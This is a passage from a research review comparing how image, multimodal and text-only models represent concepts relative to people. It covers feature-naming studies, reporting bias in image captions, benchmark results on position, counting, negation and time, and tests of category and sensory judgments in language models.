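Single DINOv2 features matched the bird properties poorly. With combinations of features, DINOv2's best scores were slightly higher than CLIP's for two types of sparse autoencoder and lower for the other two. On everyday objects, the two models gave similar results. DINOv2 achieved this even though Klotz and colleagues used a much smaller version of it than of CLIP. These results suggest that DINOv2 has much of the relevant information but divides it into features that match the labels less neatly.

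*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a description in words could predict a feature's behavior. One AI model captioned small parts of the photographs. A language model used the captions to explain what activated a feature, then predicted from that explanation how active the feature would be elsewhere. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activity. DINOv2 scored higher than SigLIP in five of nine settings. On ImageNet photographs, for example, DINOv2 scored 0.43 and SigLIP 0.32 with one type of sparse autoencoder, but with another type DINOv2 scored 0.28 and SigLIP 0.35. The captioning model was told to describe textures, shapes and colors, which may have favored DINOv2.

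Naming a feature also depends on the tools available. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names the features of a modified CLIP automatically by finding which of 98,619 English words activate each one most. For most features, these words agreed with the images that activated them. DINOv2 has no text network, so this method can't name its features directly, but they may still be familiar to people.

Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, described DINOv2's representations with English names. They trained a linear map from the image model to a language model whose text features already had labels, and penalized results that those features could not reconstruct. Both models stayed fixed during this training, so DINOv2 probably already represented many of the distinctions that the labels name. When a labeled feature corresponded to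 an object in the picture, its strongest activity fell within the box around that object 92.7% of the time for DINOv2, but only 20.1% for CLIP. CLIP's loss compares whole images with whole captions, so it does little to train the model to represent where objects are.

A plausible name for a feature can still be wrong. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) point out in *Beyond Semantics* that a CLIP feature labeled "dog" may respond to the whole animal or mainly to the texture of fur. Also, none of these feature comparisons used a CLIP and a DINO trained on the same images, so CLIP's greater number of features for countries, for instance, could come from its more varied training pictures. Applying sparse autoencoders to the matched pair that Liu and colleagues trained would help to show whether such differences come from the images or from the language.

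### Mixtures of text and other data

Developers can also train one network on text, images and video together. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) compared training on text alone with training on several mixtures, in controlled experiments that help show whether adding other data weakens what a model learns from text. Adding video without captions slightly improved the prediction of ordinary web text. A mixture that also included captioned images and recordings of actions made that prediction only slightly worse.

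*More Than Seeing* (2026) reverses the usual caption experiment by keeping the text and removing the pictures. Its models trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion tokens from documents that combine text and images, with or without the pictures. The pictures made almost no difference to how well the models predicted pure text at any scale. They did help the models predict text that accompanied images, and this benefit grew with the computing power used in training.

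These results make it less likely that pictures or video displace the concepts a model needs to predict human writing. The evidence is indirect, because two models can predict text equally well while representing it differently, and neither experiment compared the models' concepts with people's. In runs on a trillion tokens each, *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) found that about 70% text worked best for preserving language ability. About 25% was enough for understanding images, and generating images needed very little data. A developer who wanted to preserve a model's language ability would therefore have reason to keep the mixture mostly text, even while adding a lot of visual data.

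## Counts of what image captions leave out

Reporting bias is the gap between what is true or visible and what people bother to say. It matters because a model that learns to match images with captions can ignore any difference the captions don't reflect. People easily notice where things are, how many there are, what is absent, and what happened before or after, but they rarely mention these in captions.

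### Reporting bias in ordinary text

*Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition* (Gordon and Van Durme, 2013) described the problem for programs that learn facts by reading, which often assume that the more frequently people write something, the more likely it is to be true or typical. In about a trillion words of web text, "murdered" appeared 2.8 million times and "breathed" 0.7 million times. "Was late" was 15 times as common as "was on time". In the United States in 2006, motorcycles crashed 101,474 times and airplanes 83 times, but the text had more than twice as many mentions of plane crashes as of motorcycle crashes.

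Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons why people leave facts out of what they write. People try to be informative, so they mention that a pencil is blue but not that it is yellow. They also write about what interests them, so a report on a forest fire covers the houses destroyed but not the chipmunks killed. Some knowledge, such as the fact that a solid object can't be in two places at once, hardly ever appears in writing because people acquire it by living in the world.

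Text can imply facts it doesn't state. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "the tree had no branches" is only worth saying because most trees have them. A model trained on whole books and websites can learn from many such clues, but captions are probably too short to contain many.

### Why people omit position, number, negation and time

Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, used the philosopher Paul Grice's work to predict what captions would omit. Grice argued that people in conversation follow unspoken maxims to say as much as the listener needs and no more, to say only what they have evidence for, to stay relevant, and to be brief and clear. Someone writing a caption usually doesn't know who will read it or why, so these general maxims largely determine what the caption includes.

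Most people would caption a picture of a cat to the left of a dog as "a cat and a dog". Mentioning the position would suggest that it matters, and "left" could mean the viewer's left or the dog's. People sometimes mention position when one object is the natural reference point for another, as in "a poster above a bed", but hardly anyone would write "a bed under a poster".

Counting six cats takes more effort than writing "a group of cats", and few readers need the exact number. Nobody would write "there are no parrots" under the picture of the cat and dog unless someone had mentioned parrots. Negative statements also take people longer to process than positive ones. As for time, a caption for a photograph of a boy throwing a ball doesn't need to say that the ball will fall, because readers know that. When the next event is less obvious, the writer may not know what it was.

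### Counts in four sets of training data

Kamath and colleagues tested these predictions by searching training data for a short list of words. For position they used "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of". For number they used two to ten, as words or digits. For negation they used "not" and "n't", and for time "before" and "after".

Many matches, such as "jeans under $25", had nothing to do with the picture. The researchers therefore read 100 matches of each type from each data set and scaled the counts by the share that described something visible. In LAION-2B, a collection of web images and their accompanying text, this lowered the share of captions with a number from 8.8% to 1.7%, and the share with a position from 0.3% to 0.1%.

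| Data | Source of the text | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B | Web pages | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | Paid caption writers | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | Largely GPT-4, plus academic data sets | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo training data | Paid speakers, plus academic data sets | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

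These are rough estimates. The position list has only four phrases and leaves out "on", which Kamath and colleagues dropped because it usually appears in phrases such as "on sale". Even so, the figures are very low for distinctions that people use constantly.

Rarity alone doesn't explain why a model would fail to learn these words, since 0.1% of two billion captions is still about two million. Another reason is that CLIP's loss barely rewards learning them. Suppose a batch of 32,768 pairs includes two photographs that differ only in whether a mug is to the left or the right of a plate, and their captions mention this. A model that ignores position has to guess between the two captions, which adds a loss of log 2, or 0.69, for each photograph. Averaged over the batch, learning position would lower the loss by only about 0.00004. Most batches would contain no such pair, so the model could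 find the right caption just by recognizing a mug and a plate. Kamath and colleagues similarly note that captions tend to mention position or number only after the most noticeable contents of the picture, which are usually enough to identify it.

### Tests of what the models learned

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks, in which a model has to choose the right caption for an image or, in some versions of the counting test, give a number:

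- For position, 412 photographs show two household objects, one on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other.
- For number, 507 images show between two and ten things of one kind.
- For negation, 800 cropped photographs each come with four captions of the form "a photo of a car that is not red". Three deny something true of the object, and one denies something false.
- For time, 200 questions ask whether an image shows the moment before or after an event.

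Pairs of expert annotators got essentially everything right. The table gives scores for some of the models. The CLIP models are OpenCLIP versions, which other researchers trained on public data. LLaVA and Molmo connect an image network to a language model and can answer questions.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
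| CLIP ViT-B/32 with translated captions | 27.4% | 23.3% | 15.5% | 51.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (much larger) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |

CLIP did worse than chance on negation because it ignored the word "not". Given an image of a red car, it chose the caption about a car "that is not red" because that caption contains "red". The CLIP models did best on number, which is also the most common of the four in LAION captions. But the test images came from LAION, so they may have been in the models' training data.

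Larger models and more data did not solve the problem when Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models of different sizes. The training sets ranged from 80 million to 2 billion images, and the models saw 3 billion to 34 billion examples during training. As models and data grew, errors at recognizing ImageNet objects fell steeply, but scores on position and time did not improve. Scores on negation improved very slightly, with an error rate still around 87%. Counting improved, but at that rate a model would need several orders of magnitude more computing power to match people.

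Captions from other languages didn't help either. Earlier researchers had improved CLIP's object recognition by translating non-English captions into English and adding them to the training data. On these tests, their model did worse than the English-only model on everything except negation. Kamath and colleagues infer that speakers of all languages omit the same things, but one model's scores are weak evidence for that. Much of its 20-point deficit in counting could be due to the English-only model having trained on the test images.

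The scaling results are stronger evidence, though Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that the trends might not hold at much larger scales. All 32 models were also trained with CLIP's loss, so the experiment can't show how much of the failure comes from the captions and how much from the way CLIP learns from them.

Comparing the other models suggests that word frequency is only part of the explanation. LLaVA's training text describes position more often than Molmo's (4.7% against 2.2%), but Molmo scores 50 points higher on the position test. Molmo also learned from coordinates that mark where objects are, and the word counts exclude those coordinates. On the time test, Molmo scores over 20 points higher than the largest CLIP model, although descriptions of time are almost as rare in Molmo's data as in LAION. Molmo's language model had presumably already learned from ordinary text what "before"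 and "after" mean.

### Why colors are easier

People often omit colors too, especially expected ones. They write "green banana" more often than "yellow banana". CLIP-style models still learn colors fairly well, partly because color words are common in captions. "Black" appears in 3.2% of LAION captions, about 30 times the estimate for all four position phrases combined.

Kamath and colleagues also point out that colors combine with objects in a simple way. Black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same color, so a model can learn "black" from one and apply it to the other. It can recognize a yellow banana even if captions rarely call bananas yellow, because it has learned "yellow" from other things and "banana" from other captions. Pictures of people before a game and before an exam share no visible feature that means "before", so a model needs many more examples to learn what the word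 means in a picture.

This suggests that the models do worst on distinctions that people rarely mention and that look different from case to case. A distinction that people rarely mention in one context may cause little trouble if they mention it often in others.

### Where current models stand

The proprietary models that Kamath and colleagues tested are now old. Even so, OpenAI's o1, from 2024, scored 97.6% on position, 97.0% on time, 88.2% on number and 64.7% on negation. Strong models now score about as well as people on the simple position test.

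Current models usually get questions like these right, but not every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question combines counting with negation by showing several coffee mugs and asking how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but they got all four variants right on repeated attempts in an average of 85.8% of families. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports a top score of 92.4%, by GPT-6.2 Astra.

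Visual perception accounted for 73% of the remaining errors, although only 58% of the questions included a picture. Letting models reason for longer helped much less with these errors than with those on text. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the perception errors included misjudging position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). These are the kinds of error one would expect from reporting bias.

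Models do much worse on harder pictures. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions that three people all answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra, the best of eight models, got 65.6% right, even with a question counted as correct if any of three tries was right. It scored 27.5% on counting and 56.5% on questions about relative orientation. In one picture, a fox faces the viewer but looks to the left. All four models whose answers the researchers published answered on every try that it was looking at the viewer.

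Both benchmarks exaggerate how often models fail in everyday use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had gotten wrong, and Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. This selection also makes scores for different skills hard to compare. For example, GPT-6 Astra's 65.4% on color in HumanSightBench doesn't show that color is as hard for models as most other skills, because the easy color questions may have been removed.

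On some spatial questions, models now do better than people. *FlowBench* (2026) tested judgments about a scene after a movement. GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2% and people 87.2% on questions such as which object is closer or further left. The model scored 85.6% and people 71.3% on questions such as how many objects are near another one. The people and the model answered different subsets of the questions, so the margins are approximate. But a model that does this well has usable concepts of position and number, at least for these scenes.

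Reporting bias can't explain all the remaining failures. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers to questions that call for intuitive visual reasoning. The two most common causes were missing a decisive visual cue (21%) and misidentifying an object, person or role (20%). Captions are full of names for objects and people, so a lack of such words can't explain the misidentifications.

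Some failures may come from how models search a picture. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), which includes tasks such as counting regions or connected shapes, GPT-5.5 solved 10.6% of the problems and people solved 96.1%. Counting connected shapes requires keeping track of which ones have been counted, and a model might fail at this even if every caption in its training data gave exact numbers. *Human Cognitive Benchmarks Reveal Foundational Visual Gaps in MLLMs* (2025) is closer to the caption argument. It attributes many of the models' apparent strengths to recognizing familiar concepts, and finds the models weak at visualization and spatial reasoning.

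### Asking people for what they usually omit

If people leave out position or time because nobody asks about them, different instructions should change what they write. Kamath and colleagues had online participants caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. The first three came, with minor changes, from the LLaVA-1.5, PixMo (part of Molmo's training data) and COCO data sets. The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions call for the number and position of objects, while COCO's tell writers not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The researchers wrote the fourth set, which calls for all four kinds of information. The table gives the share of captions that contained each kind.

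| Kind of information | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Instructions by Kamath and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

Asking for one kind of information did little to increase the others, and asking for longer captions also had little effect. When participants had to write at least 50 words under the COCO instructions, half of the captions included a number and a fifth included a position, but none included negation or time. With only 50 or 100 captions in each group, small differences mean little, but the increases in negation and time are far too large to be chance.

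The photographs were the same throughout, so participants could evidently see and describe these things but left them out unless asked. A model trained on captions therefore tends to learn what people mention, which is less than what they perceive and know. It could sort objects into human categories and still not distinguish left from right. The THINGS similarity judgments would not reveal this failure, because they compare kinds of object regardless of where an object is or how many there are.

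Training without captions may preserve some human distinctions better. For example, DINOv2's labeled features matched the locations of objects far more closely than CLIP's did. People care a lot about where things are, though they rarely mention it in captions.

Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect a large training set with their new instructions, so they ran a small test on counting. They further trained LLaVA-1.5-13B, which had scored 49.8% on the counting benchmark, on about 26,000 examples. Its score rose to 50.7% when 6.9% of the examples involved counting, and to 54.4% when 39% did, the same share their instructions had produced.

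The difference between the two versions is about 19 of the 507 questions. The extra examples also came from an existing set of counting questions, with equally many examples of each count from two to ten, the same range the benchmark covers. The test therefore shows that practice at counting helps somewhat, but not that captions written under the new instructions would help. The model still got nearly half the questions wrong, and Kamath and colleagues think the correction may need to come earlier, in pretraining.

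### Adding missing details to captions and pictures

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) edit existing data instead in *Towards Reporting Bias in Visual-Language Datasets*. They start from the problem that one caption can fit very different pictures. "A dog runs with a tennis ball in its mouth" could describe a black dog on snow or a brown dog on grass, so the caption doesn't teach a model to tell them apart.

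Their method first uses ChatGPT to list objects that a captioned picture might contain, including ones the caption doesn't mention. A separate program checks which of them are there. ChatGPT then writes two contrasting descriptions of an object, such as "a blue boat" and "a red boat", and an image generator repaints the object to match each one. This produces two nearly identical pictures whose captions differ in one detail. When both pictures appear in a batch, CLIP can't match each one to its caption just by recognizing a boat. The method therefore addresses both the weakness in the loss and the words missing from captions.

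Wu and colleagues applied this to up to about 288,000 captioned images, which gave them about 586,000 new examples after they filtered out doubtful ones. They then trained OpenAI's CLIP further on both the original and new examples, and compared it with a version trained for the same number of steps on the originals alone. The version trained on both was better at distinguishing captions such as "the paved road and the white house" from "the white road and the paved house". It kept improving on such tests as the researchers added data, while the other version stayed level or got worse. Ordinary image search improved only slightly. For example, the model ranked the right image first for 35.6% of COCO captions, up from 34.6%.

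The method depends on the quality of its tools, and performance dropped markedly without the filtering. It also covers only color, shape, material and whatever other attributes ChatGPT lists, so it doesn't address number, negation or time. Because the details come from ChatGPT, the new captions still describe the world in terms that people commonly use. They teach a model more human distinctions, but none that language doesn't already express.

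### Omissions in captions written by models

Developers increasingly use captions written by other models. These could in principle describe everything in a picture, and the matched training experiments showed that they can be much better than web text at naming the objects in a photograph. But the models that write them learned from human text, and so also learned people's habits about what to mention.

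LLaVA-1.5's developers used GPT-4 to write much of its training text and asked it to include the number and relative positions of objects. The text uses number words slightly more often than COCO's human captions (12.4% against 10.8%). But after checking by hand, Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 6.0% of it described a visible number, compared with 10.4% for COCO. Many of the other keyword matches were mistakes, such as "left of" where the object was on the right. A model that can't judge position because its training data rarely described it may then write false captions for the next model.

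Better captioning models would make fewer such mistakes, but they could still leave things out. The LLaVA-1.5 instructions didn't request time or negation, and both remained rare. A model that can locate every object precisely may still write "a cat and a dog", because people write captions that way, unless its developers ask for more detail.

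## Tests of the concepts of models trained only on text

A language model trained only on text never sees a dog, so anything its concept of a dog shares with the human concept comes from what people write. The model may have learned the human category, or only how people talk about it. For example, psychologists have published ratings of how typical robins and penguins are as birds. A model trained on those ratings could repeat them even if it represents the two birds alike.

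A model's answers are therefore weaker evidence on this question than its internal representations. Most studies of the strongest models still rely on answers, because outside researchers can't examine the internals of proprietary models.

### Broad categories and typical members

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared the representations of more than 40 models, the largest with 72 billion parameters, with data from three classic psychology experiments from the 1970s. The experiments covered 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and fruit. People had rated how typical each item was of its category. For example, an orange is a typical fruit and a squash an atypical one.

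The researchers took a vector for each item from each model's input layer, which stores one fixed vector per token, and from the later layers as the model processed a sentence such as "This is a robin." The k-means clustering algorithm then sorted the vectors into as many groups as there were human categories. Agreement between the groups and the human categories averaged about 0.45 at the input layer and about 0.55 at each model's best layer, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

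BERT-large, an early model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which equaled or exceeded the scores of models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, which are older and give each word a single vector based on the words that occur near it, also scored comparably to modern models. Broad human categories therefore seem easy to learn from text.

The exact scores are uncertain. A table in the paper's appendix lists scores of only 0.16 to 0.27 for BERT-large's input layer on the three data sets, and about 0.03 or less for Llama 3.1 70B's input layer. But the table also lists negative values for a measure that can't be negative, so it may be wrong.

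To test typicality, Shani and colleagues measured how similar the vector for each item, such as "robin", was to the vector for its category's name, such as "bird". They correlated these similarities with the human ratings. The table gives the rank correlations at the input layer.

| Model | 1973 ratings | 1975 ratings | 1978 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| CLIP's text network (ViT-B/32) | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
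| BERT-large | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

CLIP was trained with images, so its text network isn't a text-only model. In the larger language models, the layers that best separated the broad categories were no better at matching typicality.

Large models may still represent typicality despite these weak correlations. Llama's tokenizer splits items into about two pieces on average, and averaging the pieces' input vectors may poorly represent the whole word. In later layers, the vector for "robin" also has to help predict the next word. As with the vision models, re-weighting the vectors might improve the match. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that other researchers asked ChatGPT for typicality ratings and found correlations of 0.60 to 0.64 with people's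 ratings. ChatGPT's ratings may reflect knowledge that simple distances between vectors don't reveal, or they may imitate published ratings.

Shani and colleagues also followed one model, OLMo-7B, through 57 checkpoints saved during training, from about 4 billion tokens to 2.5 trillion. Agreement with the human categories rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 steps, then improved slowly over the remaining two trillion or so tokens. The layer with the best agreement moved from the 29th to the 23rd. The continued improvement is mild evidence against the idea that models develop alien concepts as they get better at predicting text. But OLMo-7B is a small model, and most of the test items are everyday objects.

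### Whether models compress more than people do

*From Tokens to Thoughts* draws a bolder conclusion, that language models compress concepts aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve more meaning. It rests on a score for any way of sorting a set of items X into groups C:

$$L = I(X;C) + \frac{\beta}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}|e_i - \bar{e}_c|^2$$

Here e<sub>i</sub> is the model's vector for item i, and ē<sub>c</sub> is the average vector of group c. The second term, called distortion, is low when the members of each group are close together. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

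$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}|c|\log_2|c|$$

It is zero when everything is in one group and highest when every item has its own. A low L means a good compromise between few groups and tight ones. Shani and colleagues set β to 1.

Suppose a model represents four animals with one number each: robin 1, bat 2, penguin 5 and seal 6. The numbers for the two animals that fly are close to each other, as are the numbers for the two that swim.

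| Grouping | Bits | Distortion | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and penguin, bat and seal (birds and mammals) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Robin and bat, penguin and seal (k-means) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| All four together | 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Each animal alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The human categories score worst in the table. In the study, too, the groups that k-means found in the models' representations always scored better than the human categories.

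That result was close to inevitable. For a given number of groups, k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion, using the same vectors as the score. The score also uses the model's distances to judge the human categories. If a person's own sense of similarity put the robin at 1, the penguin at 2, the bat at 5 and the seal at 6, scoring with those numbers would give birds and mammals 1.25 and the model's groups 5. The comparison therefore shows that human categories aren't the tightest clusters in a model's representation, which the imperfect agreement of 0.55 had already established, but not that people compress less.

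The paper suggests that the apparent inefficiency of human categories makes human thinking more flexible. Its only related test compared L with scores on a general knowledge exam across 13 models and found no significant relationship (r = −0.20).

### Kinds of dog and kinds of fir

People also divide categories such as dogs into narrower ones. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of 187 ordinary things, including dogs, pasta and fir trees, and gave the same task to eight models, two of which also process images. The researchers ranked the examples by availability, which is higher for examples that people give early and often.

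The best model, Nemo-12B, shared only 24% of its top five examples with people's top five, and 25% of its first choices. For dogs, people's top five were the Labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. Nemo's were the German shepherd, golden retriever, beagle, Labrador and Siberian husky. Both lists are reasonable, so a low overlap may reflect differences in which breeds come to mind first more than a different concept of dogs. The overlap is also hard to interpret without knowing how much the lists of two groups of Italians would overlap.

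Models also produced names that never occur in a large collection of Italian web text. Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest share of these, at 18% of its examples. Some make no sense, such as knitwear made in cross-stitch, which is an embroidery technique. But Pedrotti and colleagues also dismiss a California red fir and a geranium with oak leaves, which match the common English names of real plants. Llama 3.1 70B also listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while the Italian speakers listed 5. A model can therefore differ from ordinary people because it has learned more human vocabulary than they have.

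In another test, Pedrotti and colleagues gave the models sentences saying that a list of examples "are types of" something, and checked which ending each model assigned the highest probability instead of having it write an answer. The models chose the right category out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time. When choosing among 12 broader classes, such as plants or vehicles, they were right only 38% to 64% of the time.

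Pedrotti and colleagues infer that models struggle to build a human-like hierarchy of concepts. Reporting bias could instead explain much of the result. The Italian term for "Christmas tree" contains the word for fir, which reveals the narrower answer, and hardly anyone writes that a Christmas tree is a type of plant.

The researchers tested typicality the same way, by comparing sentences about the most and least available examples. Llama 3.1 70B favored the more available example in 61% to 73% of cases, depending on how many examples people had given for the category. Guessing would give 50%. The models that process images did no better than the text-only models on this test or at producing examples.

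### Judgments about color, sound and taste

If text gives a model only wording, its knowledge should be weakest where people rely on their senses. Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, sounds and tastes. The models received descriptions, such as the hex codes web designers use for colors. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The table shows the highest correlations with human data that the researchers highlight.

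| Judgment | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 0.89 |
| Color | 0.89 |
| Consonants | 0.57 |
| Taste | 0.54 |
| Timbre of musical instruments | 0.42 |

The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because ratings from two halves of the human participants correlated at only 0.46, compared with 0.90 for pitch. The models also rated notes an octave apart as especially similar, as Western listeners do, and GPT-4's color ratings reproduced the color wheel.

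Marjieh and colleagues collected the pitch and consonant ratings themselves, so the models couldn't have memorized them. The training text could still have covered the principles behind the ratings. GPT-4's explanations of its ratings mentioned octaves and the places in the mouth where people form consonants, which textbooks also cover. The three highest correlations are for properties that numbers describe well. A hex code specifies amounts of red, green and blue, so a model can estimate how alike two colors are by comparing digits. The results show that text contains much information about human perception, but not that the models represent colors as people do.

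A second experiment gives clearer evidence of the influence of language. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*). Given the same hex codes, GPT-4 divided the colors differently in Russian and in English, much as speakers of the two languages do. Of 330 colors, *sinij* was GPT-4's most frequent answer for 18 and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 among Russian speakers. The colors were the same in both languages, so they can't alone explain why the boundaries differed. But GPT-4 had to choose from a list of words in each language, so its internal representation of the colors could have been the same both times.

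Text seems to convey less about bodily experience. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words on 18 scales. Some measured properties such as how pleasant or exciting a word's meaning is. Others measured how much people experience what the word refers to through each sense, or through actions of the hands, legs and other body parts. The researchers then tested whether a model agreed with individual people significantly less than people agreed with one another.

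| Type of scale | Number of scales | GPT-4 agreed as well as people | All four models, out of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 7 | 7 | 16 of 28 |
| Senses | 6 | 4 | 4 of 24 |
| Movement | 5 | 2 | 2 of 20 |

The decline fits the idea that people seldom write down what their bodies do. Xu and colleagues also suspected that training on images helps, because GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on them and GPT-3.5 and PaLM weren't. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 were largest on scales that correlate with vision, and this relationship explained 70% of the variation in the gains. For Gemini and PaLM, it explained 26%.

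However, the newer models differed from the older ones in more than their training on pictures. On taste, which has almost no correlation with vision, GPT-3.5's agreement with people fell 2.79 standard deviations short of human agreement, while GPT-4's fell only 0.05 short. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4 improved about as much on pitch and taste as on color, so better training on text could explain much of its progress.

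A model that gives poor ratings may still have the relevant knowledge. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites an experiment in which further training on some of the human sensory ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The training may have taught the model to use information it already had, or it may only have taught it how people use the rating scale.

### The odd-one-out task with and without pictures

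In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) gave two models the odd-one-out task from THINGS, with about 4.7 million triplets each. GPT-3.5 received written descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision received photographs. The researchers used each model's choices to derive 66 numbers for every object, as other researchers had done from people's choices.

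| Measure | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the same system's other choices | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest achievable on that measure | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Sorting objects into 18 human categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |

The first row measures how well the 66 numbers summarize each system's own choices, not how well those choices agree with people's. The last row is more relevant. Chance is about 10%, and GPT-3.5 came close to people without being given any pictures and did better than the model that was given photographs.

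The finer structure was less human. People's choices depended partly on whether things were white, red, black, tubular or round. Neither model had matching dimensions, but the models had separate ones for headwear, livestock and frozen treats, which people lacked. By contrast, the image classifier that Mahner and colleagues studied relied more on appearance than people do. More recent work suggests that models with vision can represent appearance much as people do. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) recovered dimensions from such models' similarity ratings of natural objects and found that they corresponded closely to the main dimensions of human perception.

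Du and colleagues also compared two open models' answers about 48 objects with the distances between the models' internal representations of those objects. For Llama 3.1, a text-only model, the similarities implied by its answers had a correlation of 0.51 with people's, and those implied by its internal distances had a correlation of 0.49. This small gap counts against the idea that the model merely imitates human judgments. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the figures were 0.70 and 0.42, so anyone who tested only its answers would have overestimated how human-like its raw representations were. The model may, however, re-weight those representations before it answers.

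*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) tested representations from Llama 3 70B directly. The representations predicted human odd-one-out choices, but less accurately than the estimated maximum accuracy of about 68%, and they differed from people on some visual properties. These results are better evidence than a model's answers alone that text can teach a model human categories of objects, and they point to the same weakness.

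A model that gives human-like answers on one task may also fail to do so on another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that similarities derived from GPT-3's triplet choices accounted for 80% of the variation in those derived from people's. But across different tasks, such as listing features and rating pairs, people's answers implied much the same arrangement of concepts, while GPT-3's did not.

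### What current models write when nobody names the categories

More recent models show an inconsistency similar to GPT-3's. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. Another model sorted the responses into four types: sensations and movements, emotions and other internal states, social content, and associations between words. The researchers tested whether the same nouns drew the same types of response from models as from people.

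No model's average correlation with people exceeded about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate with each other at an estimated 0.97. The models produced more word associations and fewer emotions and internal states than people did. They resembled one another much more than they resembled people, and larger models did no better. The human participants responded in German to German words, which could account for some of the gap. But a second experiment with a different set of words and response types gave a maximum of 0.33, compared with 0.91 for people.

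When Chlapanis and colleagues asked the same models to rate 751 nouns on 14 named dimensions, such as emotion, color and morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Larger models did better on this task. Current models would seem close to human if rating scales were the only test.

The difference might come from how developers train models to respond, not from what the models learned from text. Evidence from inside the models supports this possibility. Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on Gemma models and found features that tracked some of the human dimensions, including social and sensory ones. Strengthening a feature made the model list more properties of the corresponding type. The Gemma models therefore represent and can use some of the distinctions behind people's responses, even though their unprompted associations follow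 a different pattern.

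## Measurements of agreement between separately trained vision and language models

An image model trained only on images and a language model trained only on text can both learn to group objects roughly as people do. If they have learned the same structure, that structure may come from the world that photographs and text both describe, in which case language would be one way to learn human-like concepts rather than their source.

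Researchers measure this agreement by giving photographs to an image model and their captions to a language model, then checking whether both models represent the same items as similar. The models agree more than expected by chance, mostly about broad categories. But people took the photographs and wrote the text, so human influence contributed to this agreement.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

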